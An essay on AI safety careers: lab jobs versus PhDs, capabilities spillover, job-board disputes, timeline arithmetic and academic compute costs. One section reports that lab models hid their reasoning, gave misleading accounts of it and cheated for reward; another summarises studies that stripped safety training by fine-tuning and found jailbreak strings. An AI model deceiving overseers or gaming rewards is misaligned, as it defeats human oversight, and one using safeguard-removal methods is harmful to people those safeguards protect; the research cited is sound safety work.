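Engineers can probably move from safety to capabilities more easily than scientists can. An engineer who keeps a safety team's large training runs from crashing can do much the same job on a product team, while a scientist whose reputation rests on detecting deception would give up more by switching. No lab publishes figures on such moves, so this is a guess based on the skills involved.

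80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk to try out for other roles. It advises people who join to notice and respond if their duties change. It also warns that high pay, and shares that employees receive only if they stay, make it harder to leave.

People who join a lab may find that their opinions change along with their duties. One contributor to *Anonymous advice* noticed that people at labs tended to believe, or come to believe, that making AI safe would be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly because of wishful thinking and a desire to fit in. Another said they would not be surprised if someone joined a lab to learn machine learning, befriended AI researchers, and came to think the risk was overblown without ever hearing a good argument for that. Both recommended spending time with people outside the lab who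 worry about AI risk.

The largest example is Anthropic. Seven people left OpenAI to found it in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety, and it now trains some of the world's most capable models. Whether founding it did more good than harm depends on how much Anthropic has improved the industry's behaviour. 80,000 Hours thinks the safety policy Anthropic adopted in 2023 led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones.

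### Reputation, recruiting and the job board

Well-known scientists do the most for an employer's reputation. Ren and colleagues argue that people tend to accept research as safety work when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, even if another lab would have published much the same paper as ordinary AI research. Few people outside a company know its engineers' names. An engineer might still help by persuading friends to apply. Jones did this for Anthropic on a much larger scale with his post about great engineers.

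Career advisers also help labs recruit. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen objected to how 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety on its job board. He thought some looked like lobbying or engineering support, and the board did not warn applicants about what he considered OpenAI's risky behaviour. He argued that OpenAI had drawn Google and others into a race to build larger models, and that Anthropic was going the same way. 80,000 Hours replied that it did not think safety research at these labs was harmful overall, and that for some readers even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best next step.

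In spring 2024, several senior people left OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. They included Leike, who had moved to OpenAI from DeepMind and co-led the team. OpenAI dissolved the team after they left. It had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly never provided it. It also emerged that OpenAI had used departing employees' financial interests to get them to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

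Critics then asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. One commenter thought there was a 55% chance that a given "safety" job at OpenAI had much to do with existential risk, and a 25% chance that it reduced that risk on balance. The head of the job board replied that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to existential safety, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. 80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on the board but restricted its listings to information security and direct safety work. It also continued to list jobs at Anthropic, and one critic counted 33 of them at the time.

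The restriction excludes the jobs most likely to speed up AI, but it relies on employers to describe each job accurately. This matters more for engineers, because an advert for a job building "research infrastructure" could describe either safety or capabilities work. A real safety job can also lose its resources after someone has accepted it, as happened on the superalignment team.

### The cases for joining and refusing

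80,000 Hours began revising its article on frontier AI companies in May 2024, because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about people working for them. Its overall verdict is "it's complicated". It considers some technical safety jobs at labs among the best available, since staff can work with stronger models, more computing power and better experimental software than outsiders. But it thinks the great majority of jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI, and it tells readers to avoid those unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It also rejects the argument that somebody else would do the harm anyway, partly because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of skilled people.

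Before writing the first version, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people for their views on jobs that advance capabilities, and 11 replied. It chose people it knew disagreed with each other, so the number on each side means little, but their arguments are useful.

One contributor who favoured joining a lab noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The contributor argued that one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field, and that the benefit of having someone at a lab who understood the risks was likely to be much larger. The argument's weakness is its assumption that researchers are interchangeable. Another contributor thought that a few top researchers and engineers each accounted for a large amount of total progress. If so, a skilled engineer on a small team that trains a leading model could speed up AI by far more than a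 six-thousandth. The 6,000 figure suits beginners better, and a third contributor limited the argument to people early in their careers.

The main argument for refusing to work on capabilities is that faster progress leaves less time for safety research. One contributor imagined a safety problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it, in a world that survives for only five years after AGI arrives. Researchers could do half the work in those five years. The other half would take 10 years without AGI, so they would have to start at least a decade before it arrives. Bringing AGI forward would shorten that decade. The same contributor thought capabilities work could be acceptable if a careful team kept it secret, but doubted that many teams would.

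Christiano answers that most of the useful safety work will happen on systems close to the dangerous ones, so the years just before and after AGI matter more than the present. The two sides disagree about whether today's safety research will still be useful by then. An engineer who thinks it mostly won't be has less reason to worry about spillover, but also less reason to expect a safety job today to achieve much.

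### What lab staff said in 2026

In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. One cause was reinforcement learning, since more capable models become better at cheating to earn a reward. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

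If safety concerns are delaying a release, an engineer who solves a safety problem also helps the company sell a more powerful model. The dispute over RLHF raised the same issue, but here there is less doubt that the safety work matters commercially. Keeping the models inside the company would not remove the problem. Mills quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Better monitoring would also let a company give its internal models more AI research to do, which could speed up progress even if no product reached the public.

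Mills's report does not settle whether an engineer should take a safety job at a lab. Her two dozen sources were mostly anonymous and made up a small part of two large companies, and she does not say how many of them worked on safety. They also disagreed about whether the problem is fixable, which matters most to the decision. If it is, the labs need more good safety engineers, whose work may justify the spillover, but otherwise an engineer who joins may help a company release something that nobody can control. Anthropic's alignment lead, while still working there, wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

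## 2022 to 2024: the case for research training

While labs were asking for engineers, some advisers began to worry about who would choose the projects those engineers worked on. They still told strong programmers they could skip a PhD, but mainly if they wanted to be research contributors. Several again recommended a PhD for people who hoped to become research leads.

### The 80,000 Hours review

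In July 2023, 80,000 Hours published its review of careers in technical safety research. The organisation said that a strong software engineer could apply for contributor jobs straight away, even without a background in machine learning, and that someone who could get into a top-ten machine-learning PhD programme was on track to become a lead.

The review favours lead roles but puts personal fit first, and it does not estimate how much more good people do as leads than as contributors. It describes a PhD as practically the default for future leads, because the degree gives students practice in setting and carrying out a research agenda and the vast majority of leads have one. A contributor can become a lead without a PhD. For people who want to remain contributors, an engineering job is often better preparation.

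The number of leads with PhDs is weak evidence that the degree made them good at the job. Many started out when employers such as DeepMind required a PhD for research posts, so few people had the chance to show they could lead without one.

80,000 Hours tells readers to compare the particular PhD and job they could get. Someone who wants to lead might learn more from an attentive manager in industry than from a professor who is rarely available. 80,000 Hours also warns that PhD students spend long periods working alone with little feedback, which some people find extremely difficult.

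A PhD takes four to six years. An applicant to a top-20 programme probably needs a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Some people first spend a year or two as a research assistant to get the publications and references, which brings the total to between five and eight years.

The review has changed little since 2023. 80,000 Hours now writes "companies" instead of "labs", has dropped Oxford from a list of universities with safety groups, and dates its estimate of the field's size to 2022. It gives the same advice on PhDs and still considers it plausible that transformative AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s.

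### Gleave's case for a PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (March 2024), gives the fullest argument for a PhD. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI and enjoyed his own PhD at Berkeley. He had also reviewed the 80,000 Hours article, so the two pieces are not independent.

Gleave did not think most people in AI safety should do a PhD. He advised anyone who wanted to be an excellent contributor to join a great team as a research engineer, where they would learn experimental skills faster than at a university. He worried that people who wanted to lead were also taking engineering jobs or working on their own.

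His argument started from a shortage of people who could develop a promising new research agenda and teach others to do the same. He accepted that the field might need something else. If existing approaches to safety are more or less sufficient, the most valuable work may be to implement them and make them work at scale, which is largely engineering.

Gleave thought it took about five years to become good at forming research agendas. People have to work on many projects and find out which ideas fail. Strong engineers can test more ideas in the same time, but they still have to learn from the results.

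A mentor can speed this up. Testing an idea may take six months, so a researcher who learns only from finished projects might get feedback ten times in five years. A student who takes a new idea to an experienced researcher every week could get feedback about 250 times in the same period. But the mentor's reaction is only a prediction, and students may also learn the mentor's mistakes. Gleave advised students to learn how several good researchers think, and expected them to eventually disagree with their supervisor.

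Richard Ngo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, had also stressed mentors in *AGI safety career advice* (2023), telling people with little research experience to make finding the best possible one their main priority, whether in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company. Most of the best mentors were not yet working on alignment. But because PhDs take years and powerful AI might arrive soon, he wanted students to choose a supervisor who would welcome alignment research. Leike, by contrast, had told students in 2016 to leave safety until late in their studies.

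Ngo thought that people from mathematics and physics often spent too long on theory before they started. He considered first-year undergraduate mathematics enough for deep learning, and coding a much more important prerequisite. He told junior researchers to assume that their conceptual ideas were useless until they had turned them into code or proofs. On this view, even a future lead has to learn much of an engineer's job.

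Gleave believed that good universities offered mentors and freedom. Professors in top departments have more than ten years of research experience, and they benefit when their students succeed. Students usually have funding for three to five years, long enough to try at least two ambitious agendas. They also learn to write papers that persuade researchers outside AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to spend the time that papers take, so people who move into industry early may not develop this skill.

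### What readers disputed

In the replies to Gleave's post, one reader objected that many PhDs teach bad research habits, such as writing obscurely, fighting over credit or even committing fraud. The reader thought almost any other job was better than a PhD under a bad supervisor. Gleave agreed that applicants should question a professor's current students before accepting a place. But he thought even an ordinary PhD taught people to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. He often found these practices missing from safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring. The papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used few seeds, which suggests that universities do not teach these practices reliably either.

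Another reader, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students spent less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. If that is typical, a PhD gives much less practice in choosing questions than Gleave supposed. But the estimate comes from one person in another field, and a machine learning student with a hands-off supervisor may have far more freedom.

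Gleave's conclusion also requires the alternatives to be worse. Independent researchers work alone, and he thought most people needed at least an hour with a mentor every other week. Contributors at companies usually work on projects their managers choose. Safety nonprofits often have fixed agendas too, and their staff may be too junior to mentor well.

Some readers thought this underrated the labs. One expected industry to train many more alignment researchers than universities would, and guessed that five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most PhDs, or slightly better. Another had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little mentoring. Their manager gave them research guidance, and they had spent a lot of time on their own ideas, but they warned others not to generalise from their unusual case.

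Neither side had figures comparing how similar people fared after a PhD and after an engineering job. Gleave conceded that some companies would teach a future lead more than a PhD would, and he recommended that some people spend a year or two in engineering before a PhD. He advised them to look for work they could publish and to keep their spending low, because a student's stipend would feel like a large pay cut.

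Gleave acknowledged that PhD students learn to predict whether a project will work, but learn little about whether its result would make AI safer unless people around them care about safety. Gleave also acknowledged that many have mental health problems. When a reader said that people avoided PhDs because they were depressing and badly paid, Gleave replied that much of the strain came from learning to do open-ended research, whether in a university or elsewhere. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left an AI safety PhD in Germany, lists a low probability of impact among its reasons, though the writer is less confident that the advice applies outside Germany.

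Gleave suggested exploring PhDs and engineering jobs in parallel, because the best offer in one is usually better than a typical offer in the other. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also recommends applying while still unsure, since applying takes little effort compared with doing the degree.

### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS tested the claim that research leadership was the field's main bottleneck. In winter and spring 2024, yams (an online name), Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. They found that the claim was only partly true and applied mostly to medium-sized organisations. Even those often needed people who could manage and cooperate more than they needed people with original ideas.

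The study, published in May, divides researchers into three types:

- Connectors link theory to experiments and form new research agendas. Christiano and Shlegeris are examples.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to do next. The main example is Ethan Perez, who has contributed to a wide range of empirical projects.
- Amplifiers understand the research well enough to take part, but are most useful for managing people, coordinating projects and communicating.

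| Type of organisation | Greatest need | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical nonprofits and similar groups with under 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| The same kind of group with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Labs wanted Iterators because the labs had a backlog of experiments and questions that nobody had turned into experiments. Most small groups had formed around one Connector's ideas and had little need for another. As these groups approached 20 staff, they needed Amplifiers to manage everyone. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, but they valued Connectors more than the labs did.

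"Iterator" describes a way of working, so both research engineers and research scientists can be Iterators. The type is still distinct from the research engineer, because small groups ranked machine-learning engineers separately and because experienced Iterators design their own follow-up experiments and predict the results, which takes research taste. Iterators also don't have to be scientists with a research agenda. Beginners may work on a problem simply because they have heard it is useful, and some never lead a team.

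A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that the study undervalued research engineers. The team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on finding concepts inside a large model, would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them, but its most important vacancy was for managers. One of the study's authors answered that research engineers were close to the Iterator type, and that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. A lab can therefore need a manager most urgently and still need many more Iterators in total.

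These findings are a problem for Gleave's argument, because someone who spent five years learning to form research agendas might have found few employers who wanted a new one. But the study mostly reflects the needs of existing organisations. One reader compared this approach to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A person with a new agenda may have to start an organisation, and yams and colleagues deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

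The study also supports the route from contributor to lead. It suggests that Iterators with enough experience often did well in jobs suited to Connectors, and it reports a decision to favour Iterators when choosing people for MATS. Connectors took much longer to train, and the interviewees who could identify good ones usually needed weeks of conversation to do so.

The table is a rough guide. It gives rankings without showing how many interviewees came from each type of organisation or how many vacancies they had. The interviewees also disagreed about future needs, and they spoke before AI systems wrote much of the labs' code. That had changed by the time of MATS's later study.

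### How long a PhD takes to pay off

A student may graduate too late to influence how people build powerful AI. To see how much this matters, suppose that powerful AI arrives in $T$ years and that safety research is useful only until then. Someone who starts work now does one unit of good a year. Someone else does a PhD lasting $d$ years, produces $f$ units a year as a student, and then $m$ units a year as a researcher. The PhD does more good if

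$$m > \frac{T-fd}{T-d}$$

The table gives the value that $m$ must exceed. A PhD on an unrelated subject has $f=0$, and one that includes useful safety research has $f=0.5$. These values are illustrative.

| Years until powerful AI | Four years, unrelated | Six years, unrelated | Four years, safety | Six years, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.00 | Never | 3.00 | Never |
| 7 | 2.33 | 7.00 | 1.67 | 4.00 |
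| 10 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.13 | 1.21 |

If powerful AI is 20 years away, even a six-year PhD on an unrelated subject has to make later safety work only 43% more valuable to justify the time it takes. If powerful AI is seven years away, the same PhD leaves one year for safety work, and that year would have to be as valuable as seven years of work without the PhD. On the same seven-year timeline, a four-year PhD in safety would have to make later work only 67% more valuable.

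Gleave reasoned similarly. He thought learning to lead was unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years, but much better if it was likely within ten, since that left about five years to work as a lead. A reader pointed out that AI arriving "within" ten years could arrive next year. Another answered that research does not have to be useful in every future, and that if a PhD makes someone's research three times as good, it may be enough for that research to be useful in half of them.

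In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023), an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, with a median date for AGI of July 2027. The forecast still gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, and would be worthwhile if it made the career 2.2 times as valuable.

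The calculation assumes that somebody who finishes just before AGI has a whole career ahead, so it can understate the harm of delay. It can also overstate the downside of a PhD, because it leaves out the value of research done as a student. Lawsen compared a PhD to an entry-level research job and pointed out that beginners in industry also spend their first years learning.

He concluded that people should mainly consider how well a particular PhD suited them, since fit could change its value by more than the delay would. 80,000 Hours links to his post and takes the same position, adding that a student can drop out if AI starts to look closer than expected.

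One reader thought Lawsen had left out the main reasons for urgency. The safety field was growing by perhaps 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, so early work to build the field was worth much more than later work. The reader estimated that a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 years of work a decade later. Steady growth of 10–20% over the decade would make it worth 2.6 to 6.2 years. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year cannot replace 10 people working for ten years.

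Lawsen agreed that growth mattered but replied that a PhD replaces someone's most junior years, when they would have achieved least anyway. Research leads might also become more valuable as inexperienced people joined and needed direction. Another reader argued that forecasts of shorter timelines should raise the level of fit needed to justify a PhD, even if fit remains the most important factor. This seems right, and it means forecasts could change the decision for people with borderline fit.

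### Forecasts in 2026

By 2026, estimates by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster who tends to expect AI early, left less time but still covered a wide range. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Ord (2026) argued for planning across that range. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned or double the rate of scientific and technological progress. The discussion of his essay breaks down Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

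Someone who applies for a PhD this winter would start in autumn 2027 and finish between 2031 and 2033. If the chance within each term is spread evenly, Kokotajlo's forecast implies about a 49% chance that transformative AI arrives after a four-year PhD and 35% after a six-year one. By Lawsen's method, to be worthwhile, a four-year PhD would have to make the rest of the career about 2 times as valuable, and a six-year PhD about 2.9 times. Lawsen's 2023 figure for a six-year PhD was 2.2, though the definition of the event differs between the two forecasts.

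Ord expected more time, telling Wiblin in August 2026 that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, although he could not rule it out within nine months. In his essay, he applies the same reasoning as Lawsen to other long projects. For example, a book with a one-in-five chance of coming out too late keeps 80% of its expected value.

A reader of the essay gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating AI research within five years, and thought most people should plan for short timelines despite the uncertainty. The reader expected work done now to have more influence if AI came soon, because fewer people were working on the problem and the danger was greater. Todd told Qureshi that AI systems could automate AI research within a few years, which should greatly change how people plan their careers. Todd's view gives timing more weight than the 80,000 Hours review does.

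Lawsen's claim still holds for someone who would be an outstanding researcher and a poor engineer, or the reverse. It is too strong for someone with a good offer of each kind, because a twofold or threefold penalty is then enough to decide between them. Nobody has measured how much fit changes a person's impact, so advisers cannot show that it usually outweighs a penalty of that size. A PhD looks much better on short forecasts if the student can do useful safety research from the first year. But Lawsen argued that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from larger versions of current models, which are harder to study at a university than at a company.

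## Computing power and academic careers in safety

In 2024 a typical academic in AI could run an experiment on about four graphics processors (GPUs) for a few days at a time, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 researchers, mostly PhD students, at 35 institutions. The publication *Transformer* estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 required more than 100,000 GPUs. A PhD student in empirical safety research therefore needs either a question that can be answered with a few GPUs or access to someone else's machines.

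### How far universities trail companies

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the gap the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*, a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their share of the main AI conferences, while other universities fell behind.

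In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took 650 notable models (widely cited, historically important or the best of their time) and picked out those that used the most computing for their period. Academic labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built 81% of them in 2022.

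According to the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, teams with industry authors used equipment five times as powerful, on average, as purely academic teams did. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team, though some had equipment no better than an ordinary university group's.

The gap in large models has not closed since. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from a university. For the computing power available to individual academics, the paper still cites a 2024 survey with the same figures as Khandelwal and colleagues', so it is hard to tell whether students have better access now.

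In a survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their university's machines at three out of five or lower. Forty-one percent said their cluster could not run a job across several machines at once, and one respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a GPU. The researchers recruited respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted people who were dissatisfied with their computing resources.

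Access to GPUs also varies widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s, the best chips at the time. In Australia, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three users.

Academics still publish a great deal with this equipment. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and academics wrote more than three times as many papers as industry researchers did. Four is probably an underestimate. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and when Hao and colleagues checked 140 papers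 with their first authors, 46% of them had used more GPUs than they reported.

It is unclear how much better the research would be with more computing power. Hao and colleagues found that papers from groups with more computing power tended to get more citations, but those groups also tend to have better-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language processing conferences. Neither study measured whether the research made AI safer.

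### The missing engineers

Besides money, large clusters need dedicated staff, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out, whereas one person or a small team usually does the research for a PhD. Universities also give students little reason to fill these staff roles. Only 1.5% of the papers in Hao and colleagues' sample were about software tools or infrastructure, so a student who spends a year on a training system may have nothing to publish.

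Khandelwal and colleagues showed that good engineering can more than halve the time needed to train a model. The makers of Pythia-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With default settings, training it on four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, would have taken 41 days. After testing many combinations of memory-saving and speed-up methods, Khandelwal's team cut this to 18 days without changing the training recipe, which makes the experiment slow but practical for a student with four such GPUs.

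### What different safety questions cost

Khandelwal and colleagues report that in 2024 it cost about $650,000 to reserve a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years, or $1.86 an hour per GPU. By their figures, a university could buy the same machine for under $200,000, or about $0.57 an hour per GPU before electricity and staff. The estimates below use the rental price. They are rough, and better for comparing projects than for writing a budget, because prices vary between providers and have changed since 2024.

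The cheapest research requires only paid access to a model that a company hosts. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, at Princeton and elsewhere, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. This removed much of the model's resistance to harmful requests and cost less than $0.20.

Testing a model's answers is also cheap. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, collecting 10,000 answers would cost $300 if each involved reading and writing 1,000 tokens. Agents cost far more because they reread their instructions and earlier work at every step. At the same prices, 1,000 agent runs that each read 2 million tokens would cost $10,000, which is a lot for a group with no cloud budget.

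A researcher who wants to look inside a model or change how it computes needs the weights, but often only a few GPUs. Four A100 GPUs for a week cost about $1,250. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, searched for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. The search needs the model's gradients, so they ran it on small open-weight models. The strings also worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. Almost half of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined studied models in use and involved no training. An academic group can usually afford such work.

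The cost of fine-tuning a large open-weight model depends on the method. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith (who wrote the career guide) and Jeffrey Ladish removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with one GPU and less than $200. They trained only a small set of added parameters.

Updating all 70 billion parameters would take about 1,120 GB of memory, at 16 bytes each. Fourteen A100s could hold that much but would leave no room for intermediate results, so in practice the job needs two machines with eight A100s each, at about $5,000 a week. Many academics could not do this even if they had the money, because their clusters cannot run one job across two machines.

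Some questions require training a model from scratch, such as whether excluding dangerous material from the training data makes a model harder to misuse. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models were much more resistant to later training on that material than models with existing safeguards.

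The table uses Khandelwal and colleagues' best training times for the Pythia models, and the last column gives the rental cost for the four A100s.

| Model size | Four RTX 3090s (desktop GPUs) | Four A100s | Eight H100s | Cost on A100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day | $500 |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days | $3,200 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days | $12,700 |
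| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days | $30,400 |

An experiment like O'Brien's would cost more than $60,000, because it needs at least two models, one with the filter and one without, and because his team trained on more text than Pythia's makers did. A student with four A100s could run a version with 1 billion parameters in five weeks, but the result might not hold for larger models, as Bai and colleagues found with the side effects of RLHF.

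The last group of questions concerns a lab's own systems, for example whether its monitoring catches misbehaving agents or what its training does to an unreleased model. Outsiders can't buy access to these systems. An outsider could rent 32 A100s, which have enough memory for RLHF on Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter assistant, and imitate their five weeks of weekly retraining for about $50,000 plus the contractors' pay. But that would only copy what Anthropic did in 2022 and reveal nothing about its current models or how its customers use them.

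### Ways to get more computing

The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models that government agencies, companies and universities provide. Its pilot supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years in September 2026 to make the scheme permanent. This $7 million a year pays for a national portal, training, user support and coordination, but the chips have to come from the scheme's partners.

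ACCESS, an older NSF scheme, gives out time on national supercomputers. Researchers can get a small allocation quickly and compete for larger ones. Between 2014 and 2023, about 71% of users of these national resources were at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027, when students who apply this winter would be starting. NSF has also announced regional hubs, which will offer computing through partnerships with state and local governments.

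These schemes cover all kinds of research, and supervisors are finding it harder to win federal money to go with them. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Transformer adds that federal agencies have little appetite for alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on private donors. Several schemes are specifically for safety:

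| Scheme | What it has offered | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's cluster | Free use of 256 A100s | Researchers working on AI safety, mainly at universities |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Remote access to the internal workings of large open-weight models, with $9 million from NSF | Researchers who want to study such models but cannot run them |
| AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million and cloud credits, from a £15 million fund launched in July 2025 | Researchers in any country, at universities or elsewhere |
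| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | About $40 million in a 2025 call for technical safety research | Universities, nonprofits and individuals |
| MATS | $12,000 of computing per person in 2025 | People who win a place |
| Anthropic's fellowship | About $15,000 a month per person for computing | People who win a place and can work in the US, UK or Canada |

Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI, but that total includes a lot besides university research.

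The fellowships' computing budgets are generous by academic standards. At $1.86 an hour per A100, MATS's $12,000 would run four A100s for about 67 days. Anthropic's monthly budget would run 11 continuously, nearly three times the number a typical academic could use for a few days. Someone who cares mostly about computing may therefore do better in a few months as a fellow than in a year at an average university. But students lose the large budget when the fellowship ends, soon after learning to use it.

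Companies also offer academics access to their models. *After the Award* (2026) cites schemes from Anthropic and OpenAI, including a Claude plan for scientists and a version of ChatGPT for academic researchers. This access helps researchers answer questions about finished models, but a company can withdraw a model or change it during a study.

### Krueger's case for a university

David Krueger knew about these limits when he took a tenure-track job at Cambridge. In *AI x-risk reduction*, a 2021 post, he accepted that companies had more resources and would probably build AGI, so people there could influence how it was developed. He chose a university mainly for the effect he could have on other people. He estimated that an academic could train about 10 new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry.

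Krueger expected this to produce exponential growth, but that depends on how many of the students become professors. If all 10 did and trained 10 more each, there would be 120 new researchers after ten years. If only one did, which is closer to the usual rate for computer science PhDs, there would be 30. People trained in industry can also train others. Academia still has an advantage, but it comes mostly from the number of students one professor can supervise.

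His second reason was independence. He wanted to argue publicly for strict regulation of AI, and thought technology companies would not support employees who threatened their main business. Tenure also offered more job security than those companies did. Transformer's later reporting supports part of this. As companies began to sell AI products, from about 2022, they restricted what researchers could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. People avoided projects they did not expect the company to let them publish.

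Krueger also liked managing people and having ideas more than coding, and did not want a boss. In *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he described hiring talented people who cared about the problem and seeing what happened. He had no overall research agenda, and his seven PhD students directed their own work. Students in a group like this get early practice at choosing questions, but because they work on separate projects, they have less reason to build shared software than a lab team working on a single project.

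Much of this case does not apply to the average applicant. Krueger already had the job offer, and one reader pointed out that tenure-track jobs at top-20 universities are hard to get. Krueger also doubted that technical research could ever make AI safe enough, and thought countries and companies would have to agree not to build some systems. Being free to speak is very useful to someone with that view, but someone who thinks better training methods could solve the problem should put more weight on experiments.

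Other academics defend universities on broader grounds. Bau (2025), who leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, thinks academia exists to create purpose in students and in society, just as companies exist to provide value to customers. Hugo Larochelle, who heads the Quebec institute Mila, told The Logic that academics can work on problems that industry neglects, such as training methods that use much less energy and systems that keep learning. Besiroglu and colleagues worry about who will check companies' models if academics can't, and want governments to give researchers computing power for interpretability, safety and security.

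### The objections: scale, speed and access

A reader raised the problem of computing power with Krueger, saying that many people in language processing thought almost all the important recent work had come from industry, and that safety methods such as debate were hard to test without good models. The reader suggested that a professor in that area might achieve nothing directly and matter only through students who left for companies. Krueger suggested working with companies, pressing governments for money, and using small artificial problems, about which he was more optimistic than most. He also thought scaling laws, which predict how results change as models grow, could help.

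These answers were reasonable in 2021, and some still are. Open-weight models have since weakened the reader's objection for many experiments, because an academic can now study a capable model without training it. They help less with questions about how models behave during a lab's own training.

Slow publication is another problem. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Academics can post a paper online as soon as they finish it, so his objection applies mostly to waiting for peer review. Waiting for GPUs is harder to avoid. Adam Gleave, despite his case for PhDs, told Transformer that academic computer science is not set up to cover the cost of training frontier models or to support the engineers needed to do it.

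Working at a company does not guarantee access to computing power either. Some company employees told Transformer that they had little more than academics did. One researcher who moved from Redwood to Anthropic concluded after a year that he had overestimated how much easier experiments would be there than at a well-funded nonprofit. He had underestimated the value of the data, especially records of how hundreds of employees used coding agents. He still thought private access to the best models was overrated, partly because open ones were not far behind. A student choosing between a university and a lab therefore has reason to ask what data the lab job would give access to, as well as how many GPUs.

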